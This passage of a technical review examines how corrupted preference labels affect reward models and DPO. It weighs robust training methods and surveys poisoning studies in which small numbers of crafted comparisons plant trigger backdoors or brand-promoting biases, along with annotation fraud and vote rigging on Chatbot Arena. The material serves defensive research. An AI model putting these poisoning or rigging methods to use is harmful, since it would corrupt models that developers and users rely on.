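Suppose η is 20% and the model scores the better response two points higher. The loss on a true label would be 0.13. The corrected loss is −0.54 if the label is true and 2.79 if it is false. The average of these, with weights of 80% and 20%, is again 0.13. Kearns's correction of noisy proportions uses the same idea.

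For the logistic loss, reversing a label adds exactly z to its loss, so the formula simplifies to

corrected loss = ln(1 + e^−z) − zη/(1 − 2η).

The correction therefore adds a constant pull of η/(1 − 2η) in favour of every label. The pull is 0.33 at a flip rate of 20%, 0.75 at 30% and 2 at 40%. True labels outnumber false ones, so if the flips are random, the pull favours the right answers on average. But it favours the wrong answers on a topic where an adversary has concentrated the flips and most labels are false.

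The corrected loss also falls without limit as z grows, so a network that can memorise every label could raise its scores indefinitely. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their proof by bounding the weights. For linear scores, they show that the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data as with clean labels, the same factor as in Angluin and Laird's theorem. For neural networks, their error bound contains a term that doesn't vanish however much data the developer collects.

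In one test, 40% of the labels on movie reviews written by GPT-2 were flipped, and a reward model trained on those labels was used for reinforcement learning. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. The final reviews scored 0.78 on average with the ordinary loss, 0.94 with the corrected loss and 0.99 with clean labels. Label smoothing, which adds a share of the loss for the reversed label instead of subtracting it, reached 0.87.

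GPT-2 was already an old model in 2024, but the more important limitation is that labels were flipped at random and at a known rate. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune η on held-out data, and a developer's held-out labels may also be corrupt.

### An offset for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow arbitrary false labels but assume that they are rare. Their method, R3M, adds an offset δ to each comparison, so the probability of the recorded verdict becomes

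1 / (1 + e^−(z + δ)).

A large offset can explain away a verdict that the rewards make very unlikely. To stop the model from explaining away everything, the loss includes a penalty of λ times the size of each offset. For a given reward model, the best offset is

δ = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − z).

With λ = 0.1, for example, any label that the model doesn't already support by at least 2.2 points gets an offset that makes up the difference.

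Substituting the best offset back into R3M's loss leaves the loss unchanged above the threshold and makes it a straight line with slope λ below it. This caps the gradient from each label with respect to z at λ in magnitude, so a label that disagrees with the model by ten points has no more effect on z than one that disagrees by one point. R3M therefore reduces the influence of outliers but does not remove it.

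The resulting loss is still convex and meets the other conditions of Long and Servedio's theorem, so R3M with linear rewards fails on the same two-feature example. The cap limits how strongly a label can affect z, but a forged comparison still has more influence on the fit because its feature difference is large.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method can recover the true rewards if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. The share of corrupted labels must therefore tend to zero as the dataset grows, so a constant 5% does not meet the condition. The theorem covers a finite table of prompts and responses with bounded rewards and offsets. If those bounds allow a reward gap and an offset that add up to three points, and 5% of labels are corrupted, the corruption term in the bound on the mean squared error of the reward gaps is about 390, which is too large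 for the bound to be useful.

The theorem has a further problem as evidence for R3M. It sets λ to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, and applies it to a loss averaged over all n. Increasing an offset then always raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss, so every offset is zero. The theorem therefore applies equally to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

The experiments use penalties that allow some offsets to be positive. On three simulated robot tasks, with three kinds of false labels at three rates each, R3M did better than ordinary training in 26 of the 27 settings. In the hardest test, the false labels were on the comparisons with the largest true reward differences. With 12.5% of labels flipped this way, a simulated ant trained with R3M reached 82% of the return it could achieve with true rewards, compared with 75% under ordinary training. With 25% flipped, the figures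 fell to 26% and 21%.

Bukharin and colleagues also combined the method with DPO on Llama 2 7B, using the original human labels. An AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 64% of the time in dialogue, compared with 60% for ordinary DPO. In summarisation, the figures were 62% and 58%. The method gave positive offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarisation labels, and the judge disagreed with these labels more often than with the rest. The labels with positive offsets could be mistakes, close calls or minority tastes, so the offsets alone don't show that a labeller acted in bad faith.

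### Removing the comparisons that could do the most damage

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers nasty classification noise in which the adversary flips up to K of the N labels, so η is at most K/N. Its method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons whose flips could do the most damage, without trying to identify the false labels.

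It relies on a property of the logistic loss. If a model has fixed features and linear scores, flipping a label changes the gradient by the same vector throughout training. Suppose the model puts the true winner two points ahead. The true label pulls the score difference up with a strength of 0.12, while the flipped label would pull it down with a strength of 0.88. If the model has the two responses tied, each label pulls with a strength of 0.5. The two strengths always add up to one, so the effect of a flip doesn't depend on the current scores. The vector is the difference between the two responses' features, multiplied by DPO's scale parameter β. The same holds for a linear reward model with β = 1.

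Flipping a label reverses the vector's direction but doesn't change its length. The developer can therefore compute the length for every comparison before training, even if the labels are corrupt. Trim-K discards the K comparisons with the longest vectors and trains on the rest.

Yang and colleagues split the remaining error in the gradient into two parts. The clean bias is the change that removing K comparisons would cause even if every label were true. The surviving attack is the effect of any flipped labels still in the data. Let s be the largest length among the comparisons that remain, and T the sum of the lengths removed. Then

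clean bias ≤ (Ks + T)/N and surviving attack ≤ Ks/(N − K).

These bounds hold for any choice of at most K flips, even if the adversary knows the defence. Both are roughly proportional to K/N. For the developer with 5,000 corrupt labels among 100,000, with β = 1 and feature vectors of length at most one, the clean bias is at most 0.2 and the surviving attack at most 0.105.

However, ordinary training has a tighter bound of this kind than Trim-K. K flips can change its average gradient by at most T/N, or 0.1 in this example, and the bound for Trim-K already includes T/N as one of its terms. Trimming therefore helps only if the actual clean bias is well below its limit, which requires the removed comparisons to have roughly the same average gradient as the rest.

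Yang and colleagues turn the gradient bound into a bound on the final weights by dividing it by the curvature of the loss, assuming that training stays within a limited region. The curvature can be tiny, which makes the bound large. In their main experiment, with 384 features and 30% corruption, the bound on how far the weights can move is at least 790 if training uses all 384 directions. They measured distances of about 8 and 32 for Trim-K under two deliberate attacks.

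### Trim-K in experiments

The main experiment uses 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and flips 48,000 of them. Yang and colleagues tried three kinds of corruption. One flips labels at random, and another flips the labels with the largest potential impact. The third, a targeted attack, picks flips that together steer the model towards a policy the attacker chose.

The table shows how far each trained policy is from one trained on clean labels, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence over 100 candidate responses per prompt. The divergence is zero when two policies are identical. Some rows include a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values.

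| Training method | No corruption | Random flips | Largest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Flip-rate correction | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K works best against the largest-impact flips, but that attack uses the same ranking as the defence, so trimming removes every false label. Under the targeted attack, Trim-K removes only 42% of the flipped comparisons. This lowers the share of false labels from 30% to about 25% but also removes nearly 28,000 true labels, and trimming alone does worse than no defence.

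The flip-rate correction's performance depends heavily on whether it suits the type of corruption. It is the best method in the table under random flips and by far the worst under targeted ones, even though Yang and colleagues gave it the correct flip rate of 30% both times.

Against the targeted attack, the penalty accounts for most of the improvement, reducing the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding Trim-K reduces it further, to 0.118. WDPO, a method designed for shifts in the data distribution, does better, at 0.103, but its policy is 0.096 away from the clean policy even when there is no corruption. These figures measure distance from the policy that clean labels would have produced, not the quality of the responses.

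A corruption rate of 30% is a severe test. Yang and colleagues also ran the targeted attack at lower rates on three datasets, with 6,000 training comparisons each and only two candidate responses per prompt. At 5% corruption on the Reddit data, the divergence was 0.015 for ordinary DPO, 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.030 for Trim-K with the penalty. The penalty also made results worse at 5% on the other two datasets, but it clearly improved them on all three at 20% and 30%. A developer who expects 5% corruption might do better with no defence than with this one.

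Choosing K is also difficult, because the guarantee fails if K is smaller than the true number of flips. In a test with 20% corruption, Trim-K with the penalty beat ordinary DPO at every assumed rate from 0 to 32%. But at an assumed rate of zero, Trim-K removes nothing, so the improvement there comes from the penalty alone. Yang and colleagues then chose K by comparing each result with the policy trained on clean labels, which a real developer wouldn't have.

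The guarantees also depend on fixed features. In a neural network, the effect of a flip changes as the weights change, so a ranking computed before training can become outdated. Yang and colleagues tested a network with only eight hidden units under a 30% targeted attack. The divergence was 0.213 without a defence, 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with both the penalty and Trim-K. Recomputing the ranking every 500 steps reduced the divergence with both defences to 0.106. Trim-K without the penalty again did worse than no defence, at 0.297 with the original ranking and 0.294 with the updated one.

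## What happens to real reward models when labels are corrupted?

Most reward models lose less than a tenth of their accuracy when researchers flip 30% of the labels at random. Flips that follow a pattern in the comparisons do more damage. A few hundred corrupted records can reverse a reward model's rankings on prompts that contain a secret phrase, without changing its accuracy on ordinary prompts.

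### Random flips

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons, after flipping up to half of the labels at random. With no labels flipped, the smaller model, which has 86 million parameters, agreed with about 67% of the held-out labels. Its agreement fell by 0.9 points when 10% of the training labels were flipped, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%, and it fell to chance at 50%.

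This is random classification noise, which by Angluin and Laird's theorem multiplies the data needed by 1/(1 − 2η)². Flipping 30% of the labels should then hurt about as much as throwing away 84% of a clean dataset, or halving it 2.6 times. If each halving lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, a figure fitted to Wu's curve, the predicted losses at 10%, 20% and 30% are 1.1, 2.5 and 4.5 points, very close to the curve. The fitted figure is realistic. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, quote an earlier estimate of 1.1% per doubling for comparisons of summaries, and on a safety dataset they measured average gains of 2.4% to 4.7%.

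Random flips also shrink the differences between scores. If a model fitted the label frequencies exactly, a small gap between two responses' scores would be multiplied by 1 − 2η, so it would halve at a flip rate of 25%. A three-point gap would halve at 15%. In Wu's experiment, the average gap halved at 16% for the smaller model, which fits this calculation, but at 33% for a model with two billion parameters, which is too high to fit. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust. However, the 33% depends heavily on the curve Wu fitted, because the experiment included no flip rates between 30% and 50% and only three training runs of the larger model at each rate.

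Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. The worst result came from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, while the chat version of the same model kept 93% on the same data. The damage is greater than these percentages suggest, because guessing gets half the comparisons right. For example, a reward model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of it ends up at about 55%, only five points better than guessing.

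In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the predicted probabilities moved towards one half as the flip rate rose. A well-fitted model should do this, because random flips also pull the recorded preference rates towards one half.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) covers labels that also record how strongly someone prefers a response. It reports an average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, of 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with random labels on 25% of the data, and 75.7% with random labels on 50%. A random label favours the better response about half the time, so these rates resemble flip rates of 12.5% and 25%. On that basis, accuracy fell by four to five points with each halving of the effective data, again a nearly constant loss. But Shen and colleagues found that adding data often fails to improve RewardBench scores, so a smaller effective dataset can't be the whole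 explanation. Scores on safety questions held up well, but scores on reasoning and the harder chat questions fell further.

Honest disagreement alone can produce a high flip rate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels the true rewards would give. The results followed the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, though less tightly. The paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

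### Flips that follow a pattern

When labels flip at random, most labels on every kind of comparison remain true. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) simulates flips that are determined by features of the comparison, such as the lengths of the responses. As a result, every label is false on some kinds of comparison.

A one-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO and evaluated on how often its implicit rewards ranked clean test comparisons correctly. On HH_Golden, where the better response is usually obvious, accuracy fell from 98.9% with no flipped labels to 93.5% with 10% flipped, 83.5% with 20%, 73.3% with 30% and 58.6% with 40%. The error rate was close to the share of flipped labels, as expected if the model learns the reversed preference wherever the labels are reversed.

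If a model does better than a coin toss and then learns the opposite ranking on a fraction η of comparisons, its overall advantage over the coin toss is multiplied by 1 − 2η. The table shows how much of the original advantage remained in each experiment.

| Labels flipped | Predicted for reversed regions, 1 − 2η | Patterned flips, HH_Golden | Patterned flips, UltraFeedback | Random flips, HH-RLHF |
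|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 89% | 65% | 95% |
| 20% | 60% | 69% | 47% | 86% |
| 30% | 40% | 48% | 30% | 74% |
| 40% | 20% | 18% | 10% | not tested |

The last column comes from Wu's smaller model, and the two before it come from Xu and colleagues. Results for patterned flips scatter around the prediction, while random flips do far less damage. The models and datasets differ, so the exact size of the gap between the columns means little, but the theory predicts a gap in this direction. More data should eliminate the loss from random flips but not the loss from patterned ones.

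Larger models did better on UltraFeedback. At a flip rate of 40%, Llama 3.1 8B still ranked 65% of the test comparisons correctly, compared with 52% for the one-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues also propose a defence that learns which features go with flipped labels. On HH_Golden, it kept the smaller model's accuracy at 98.8% even when 40% of labels were flipped, but it depends on the flips being related to features the developer has included.

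The quality of the generated text was less predictable. On HH_Golden, an AI judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's 87% of the time with clean labels but only 34% of the time with 10% of labels flipped, although the implicit rewards were still 93.5% accurate. On UltraFeedback, the trained model's win rate fell from 67% to 56% with 20% of labels flipped, then rose to 65% with 30% flipped.

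Two studies disagree on whether false labels do more harm on close comparisons or on obvious ones. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, once on the comparisons with the smallest score gaps and once on those with the largest. Flips on the closest comparisons nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flips on the clearest ones left it largely intact. Under Bradley–Terry one would expect the reverse, because the label on a near-tie is almost random whether or not it is flipped. Bukharin and colleagues did find the reverse in simulated robot tasks, where false labels on the clearest comparisons were the hardest to handle. The two results are hard to reconcile, and neither is a safe guide to which labels a developer should protect.

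### Reward models with a hidden trigger

In a backdoor attack, corrupted records train a model to behave differently when the input contains a trigger, usually a word or phrase that nobody would type by accident. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, were among the first to try this on reward models. They simulated an annotator who wants the finished model to give harmful answers whenever the trigger appears. They trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF.

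With 212 corrupted comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 73% to 42.5%. With 10% corrupted it fell to 27%, so the model had learned to rank the responses backwards, choosing the wrong one about as often as the clean model chose the right one. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74% throughout. The 13-billion-parameter model behaved similarly.

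An annotator who writes both the prompts and the labels most closely matches the malicious noise model, and the result is consistent with that model's ε/(1 + ε) limit. The limit concerns errors on new comparisons from the genuine distribution. Genuine prompts never contain the trigger, so a reward model can rank every triggered comparison backwards without adding to this error. Staying below the limit therefore gives no protection against someone who later types the trigger on purpose.

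Corrupting the language model took more data. Rando and Tramèr used their reward models to train chat models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. About 5% of the comparisons had to be corrupt for the backdoor to survive, or 3% if the attacker targeted a single harmful topic or PPO went through the prompts twice. They point out that the attacker can't directly control the responses that the chat model generates during PPO, which are scored by the reward model. They also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that the developer uses the same prompts for reward model training and PPO.

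In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that uses no trigger. The attacker wants the language model to mention a particular company, organisation or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They added corrupt comparisons to two public datasets and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The datasets were the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which infers preferences from Reddit votes.

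| Experiment | Corrupt share | Accuracy on ordinary comparisons, before → after | Damage on the target, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, 7B | 0.5% | 73.1% → 74.5% | Accuracy with the trigger, 73.3% → 42.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr, 7B | 5% | 73.1% → 74.4% | Accuracy with the trigger, 73.3% → 28.2% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 4.6% | 71.8% → 71.8% | Prefers the attacker's response to a good one, 22% → 88% |
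| Baumgärtner and colleagues, SHP | 1% | 72.6% → 72.7% | Prefers the attacker's response to a good one, 65% → 90% |

A developer who checked only ordinary held-out comparisons would have approved all four corrupted reward models. Those comparisons rarely include the attacker's target, so a model can score the target wrongly and still do well on them.

The attack had a much larger effect once Baumgärtner and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter language model on the responses that the reward model scored highest. They repeated this three times and counted the attack as a success in 18 of 24 cases. On HH-RLHF, after the third round, the model mentioned the target favourably in at least 95% of its responses for all six targets, including responses to unrelated prompts. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they appeared in no more than 3% of responses.

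Baumgärtner and colleagues also put corrupt responses into the data for the language model's initial fine-tuning, which helped the attack considerably. A reward model can only reward mentions of the target that the language model produces. They estimate that corrupting the reward model alone would work only if the language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its samples. When they used a clean reward model to choose among the corrupted language model's responses, it rarely picked responses with the mentions the attacker wanted until most of the responses contained such mentions.

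### Attacks on models trained with DPO

Most later experiments use DPO, partly because it is simpler to run. DPO has no separate reward model, so an attack has one fewer stage at which it can fail. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that poisoning 0.5% of the data could make a DPO-trained model harmful if the attacker chose the comparisons carefully, while a backdoor in a PPO-trained model took at least 4%.

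In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they corrupted 3% of HH-RLHF so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen brand or political subject. The average increase in mentions ranged from less than one percentage point for Yi-1.5 9B to 82 points for Qwen 1.5 14B. Without the trigger, most poisoned models mentioned the target about as often as clean ones did, but Llama 2 13B's rate for Starbucks changed by 16 points.

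Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase grew from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was more resistant. Wu notes that production reward models typically have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more, so most of these experiments used models at or below the bottom of that range.

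A second set of experiments corrupted 5% of UltraFeedback to make responses worse on one quality when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness, as scored by another reward model, dropped by 21 to 58 points on a scale of 100, while honesty never dropped by more than 12. The damage also occurred with triggers that were not in the training data. When the training trigger was a statement that the year was 2024 or 2025, the models gave equally poor answers when told it was 2026.

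Fu and colleagues also varied the corrupt share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rises linearly with the share. At the low end, their fitted lines seem to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of corrupt data can change a model's behaviour substantially. For Llama 3 8B and mentions of Tesla, each additional percentage point of corruption multiplies the frequency by about four. According to the fitted line, the model mentions Tesla in 0.25% of responses at 1% corruption, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. A developer who tested this model at 1% could easily conclude that the attack had failed.

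The flip-rate correction of Chowdhury and colleagues did little to counter these attacks. On Llama 2 7B, it reduced the average drop in quality from 30.0 points to 28.6. This is unsurprising, because the method assumes the flips are random.

An attacker who sees the whole dataset before changing any labels, and can change nothing else, creates nasty classification noise. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, studied how few flips such an attacker needs. They started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's responses longer. On HH-RLHF, the attack lengthened the average response by 55% for Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest of their three models, and by 163% for Llama 2 13B. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, the increases ranged from 25% to 44%, with the largest for Phi-3.5-mini.

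They then looked for smaller sets of flips with the same effect. In a reward model with fixed features and linear scores, only the combined effect of the flipped labels matters, and when comparisons greatly outnumber features, many different sets of flips have the same combined effect. The theory covers that case, but the reduction partly carried over when DPO trained the entire network. The attacker needed 20% to 30% fewer flips on HH-RLHF, 8% to 13% fewer on PKU-SafeRLHF, and no fewer on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons.

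On HH-RLHF, part of this reduction weakened the attack. Phi-3.5-mini's responses grew by 27% instead of 55%, and the effect on the two Llama models was about four fifths of the original. Kusaka and colleagues measured response length, so their experiment does not show how much such an attack would reduce ranking accuracy.

### Does the fraction or the number matter?

All the limits on η are fractions, but experiments on language models cast doubt on whether a fraction is the right way to measure an attack. If it is, an attacker must corrupt ten times as many labels when the developer collects ten times as much honest data.

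In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 corrupt documents were enough to give every model a backdoor that made it produce gibberish after a trigger. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up a far smaller share of their data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes an earlier attack on instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow requests, that needed only about 100 corrupt examples.

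Both experiments used models that learn to produce text from documents or example answers, not reward models. A reward model learns from comparisons, each of which indicates only which of two responses is better. There is therefore no reason to expect the figure of 250 to apply to reward models, though the explanation probably does.

When the trigger never appears in honest data, the corrupt records are the only evidence about how to treat it, and no number of honest records on other subjects can counteract them. Under the bound for clean labels, about 100 consistent examples are enough to choose among a thousand possible rules with an error of at most 10% and 95% confidence, regardless of the size of the rest of the dataset. The bound does not fully describe a shared neural network, because training on other data also changes how the network handles the trigger, but it suggests that for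 triggers the number of corrupt records matters more than their fraction of the dataset.

Topics that honest labellers also cover are different. To cancel the honest labels on vitamins, the adversary has to match them, and their number grows with the dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, who also developed Trim-K, prove a bound of this kind for DPO with fixed features and linear scores. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular policy. Let G be the length of the gradient of the clean loss at that policy, which measures how hard the honest labels push away from it. The attacker must then flip at least

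G / (2β)

labels, where β is DPO's scale parameter and no feature vector is longer than one.

The loss in this formula is a sum over all comparisons, so for a fixed target, G grows roughly in proportion to the dataset. If the average push per comparison is 0.01 and β is 0.1, an attacker must flip at least 5,000 labels in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons and at least 50,000 in a dataset of a million, which is 5% in both cases. Yang and colleagues also cite a theorem by Nika and colleagues (2025) that an attacker who adds new comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

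The experiments on reward models don't show whether the rate or the number of corrupt comparisons matters more, because none of them varied the amount of honest data while holding the number of corrupt comparisons fixed. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the rate matters more, since the attack worked less well with two rounds of PPO at 3% corruption than with one round at 5%. But the 5% dataset also contained more distinct corrupt comparisons, about 2,100 against 1,300, so the number could also explain the result. The results of Baumgärtner and colleagues slightly favour the number. Their corrupt share was almost five times as high on HH-RLHF as on SHP, but the numbers of corrupt comparisons were much closer, at 2,000 and 3,500, and the two reward models ended up favouring the attacker's responses about equally often. This is weak evidence, however, because the clean models had very different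 preferences to begin with.

The fraction of corrupted labels may matter again when the developer trains the language model. If the prompts for reinforcement learning come from the same file, a small fraction means few triggered prompts, so the model has few chances to learn that harmful answers to them earn a high score. This could be why Rando and Tramèr's backdoor needed 0.5% of labels to be corrupted to work in the reward model, but about 5% to persist in the chat model.

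If contributors write their own prompts, three of the developer's 1,000 accounts, at 100 labels each, could submit the 212 comparisons that reversed a reward model's preferences when a trigger was present. The adversarial share α would be 0.3%. If the attack depends more on the number of these comparisons than on their fraction of the data, three accounts would still be enough after the developer recruited another 9,000 honest contributors, which would lower α to 0.03%. To cancel the honest labels on a topic that makes up 5% of traffic, the attacker would need about 48 accounts before the recruitment and about 480 after it.

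## Which assumptions fail in real annotation?

Counting three adversarial accounts among 1,000 makes sense only if each account is one person who acts alone. The limits also rest on the assumptions that comparisons are assigned to labellers at random, that the developer knows roughly how many labels are bad, that adversaries lie as effectively as possible, and that every comparison has one right answer. All of these assumptions fail in real annotation. Some failures lower the tolerable share of bad labellers to below 1%, while others raise it towards 100%.

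### Errors that arrive together

Many labellers can submit spam at once. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an *Inc.* magazine report on Scale AI, which supplies human-made training data to AI developers. According to internal documents from 2023 and 2024, contractors on a project for Google submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot-written text. A former manager said that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to a single team, and that they spammed every task. Scale called the story inaccurate and said its safeguards removed spam before anything reached a customer.

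One person can also run many accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade verified accounts on annotation platforms, because the platforms pay far more for work from Europe and the United States than for work from Kenya or India. One seller claimed to set up ten false accounts a day. A man who managed a team of workers complained that Scale's platform Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

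Suppose the developer's 1,000 accounts belong to 25 such managers with 40 accounts each, and each manager is adversarial with probability 5%. The share of adversarial labellers, α, still averages 5%. But there is a 28% chance that no account is adversarial and a 13% chance that at least 120 are, which puts α at 12% or more. With 1,000 independent people, a share that high would almost never occur. Capping the work per account doesn't help much, because the manager can open more accounts.

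Rented accounts can still produce good labels. One worker told AlgorithmWatch that poor work gets accounts suspended, so people who rent them have a reason to do the job well. The bigger problem is that several people may share an account. Methods that estimate a labeller's reliability from past labels then estimate the group's average, which may not predict the reliability of the next person to log in.

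Even honest labellers are not independent if they share a vendor, a set of instructions and a shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, illustrate the cost with a standard formula from survey statistics. If labellers come in groups of n and the correlation between two members of a group is ρ, the number of labellers shrinks in effect by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

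With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the pooled preference rate grows by a factor of 20.9, so 1,000 labellers who give one label each provide as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.6 percentage points to about 7, which is large enough that a 55% majority could go undetected. Hiring ten times as many people from the same five groups raises the effective number only from 48 to just under 50. The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, since nobody has measured it for preference labellers.

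This kind of correlation does not change the upper limit on η, but it means that collecting more labels from the same vendors soon stops reducing the error. After that, the developer can reduce it further only by adding vendors.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suspect that labelling distressing material for long periods leads people to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation, which would be a source of shared error. If 20% of labels come from people affected this way, and the effect raises their chance of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points, the pooled rate of choosing it rises by 3 points. Averaging doesn't remove this shift, whether or not the labellers are correlated.

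This hypothesis has no direct evidence so far, though the paper includes a plan for auditing it. Strain has been documented mainly among content moderators, and little is public about the conditions of people who rank responses. The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that a labeller's preference for validation grows with exposure, but testing this requires data that only the companies hold. If preferences stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in prompts, models and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

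### Pasted verdicts

Labellers who consult the same chatbot share its mistakes. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimates, from keystrokes and the text submitted, that 33% to 46% of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers it hired to summarise abstracts had used a language model. People are more tempted to use one when writing a summary than when clicking on the better of two responses, so the figure may not apply to comparisons.

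Contractors for the largest developers also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. The article doesn't include a rate.

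When labellers paste in a chatbot's verdicts, the overall error rate can fall even as most labels on one topic become wrong. Suppose honest labellers err 25% of the time on every topic, and 40% of the workforce pastes in the verdicts of the same chatbot. The chatbot is always right except on one topic, which makes up 10% of comparisons, where it is always wrong. Outside that topic, the error rate of the labels falls to 15%. Inside it, the rate rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse responses. The overall error rate still falls from 25% to 19%, so a developer who tracked only that figure would see an improvement.

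If honest labellers err 25% of the time, the majority preference on the topic flips once more than a third of labellers paste their answers, even if none of them means any harm. The ceiling is the same for deliberate adversaries.

### Workers who choose what they label

The ceiling of one half depends on random assignment, and many pipelines give labellers some choice. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a dashboard on which OpenAI's contractors select a task, read a real user's prompt, summarise the request and then rate several responses. They see the prompt only after selecting the task, but if they can then back out, an adversary can keep opening tasks until one on the target topic appears. To give 100 labels on a topic with 5% of the traffic, the adversary would have to open about 2,000 tasks, and a log of abandoned tasks would reveal this.

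Specialisation has the same effect without searching. The accounts for sale in AlgorithmWatch's investigation are sorted by subject, such as maths, physics and chemistry. Suppose only 20 of the developer's 1,000 accounts qualify for chemistry questions. If honest chemists err 25% of the time, seven adversarial accounts (α = 0.7%) are enough to reverse the majority in chemistry.

People who rate a deployed assistant write the prompts, choose which responses to rate and can return as often as they like. They choose everything except the responses themselves, which is close to malicious noise, where the tolerable noise rate is about the target error ε.

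The strongest adversary in the theory edits the finished file, and real annotation projects may face this risk too. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that *Business Insider* found 85 documents on Scale's projects in public Google Docs, open to anyone with the link. They held instructions, training data and other project materials, and outsiders could edit some of them. The article doesn't show that anyone altered a label, but restricting access to the file is much easier than using any algorithm for nasty noise.

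### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Nobody has published measurements of how well such choices work against a commercial reward model. The closest substitute is research on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each AI model one score. All the attacks below are simulations on recorded votes.

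*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that rankings changed substantially when adversaries cast 10% of 55,000 votes. Its researchers also tested whether a program could vote on the live site. They submitted votes automatically, all of them ties, and got past two bot-detection systems. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that altering the leaderboard would take roughly a thousand votes without such defences. Its researchers worked with the site's developers to add some, including a login.

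A vote helps a model most directly when that model is one of the two in the battle, which happens only about 1% of the time on a site with 190 models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, calculate that an attacker who waits for those battles may have to go through more than 10,000 battles to raise the model one place. But the scores are all connected, because a loss for one model changes how much a win over it counts. By voting strategically in every battle, the attacker can raise the model's rank with only hundreds of votes, even against 1.7 million honest ones.

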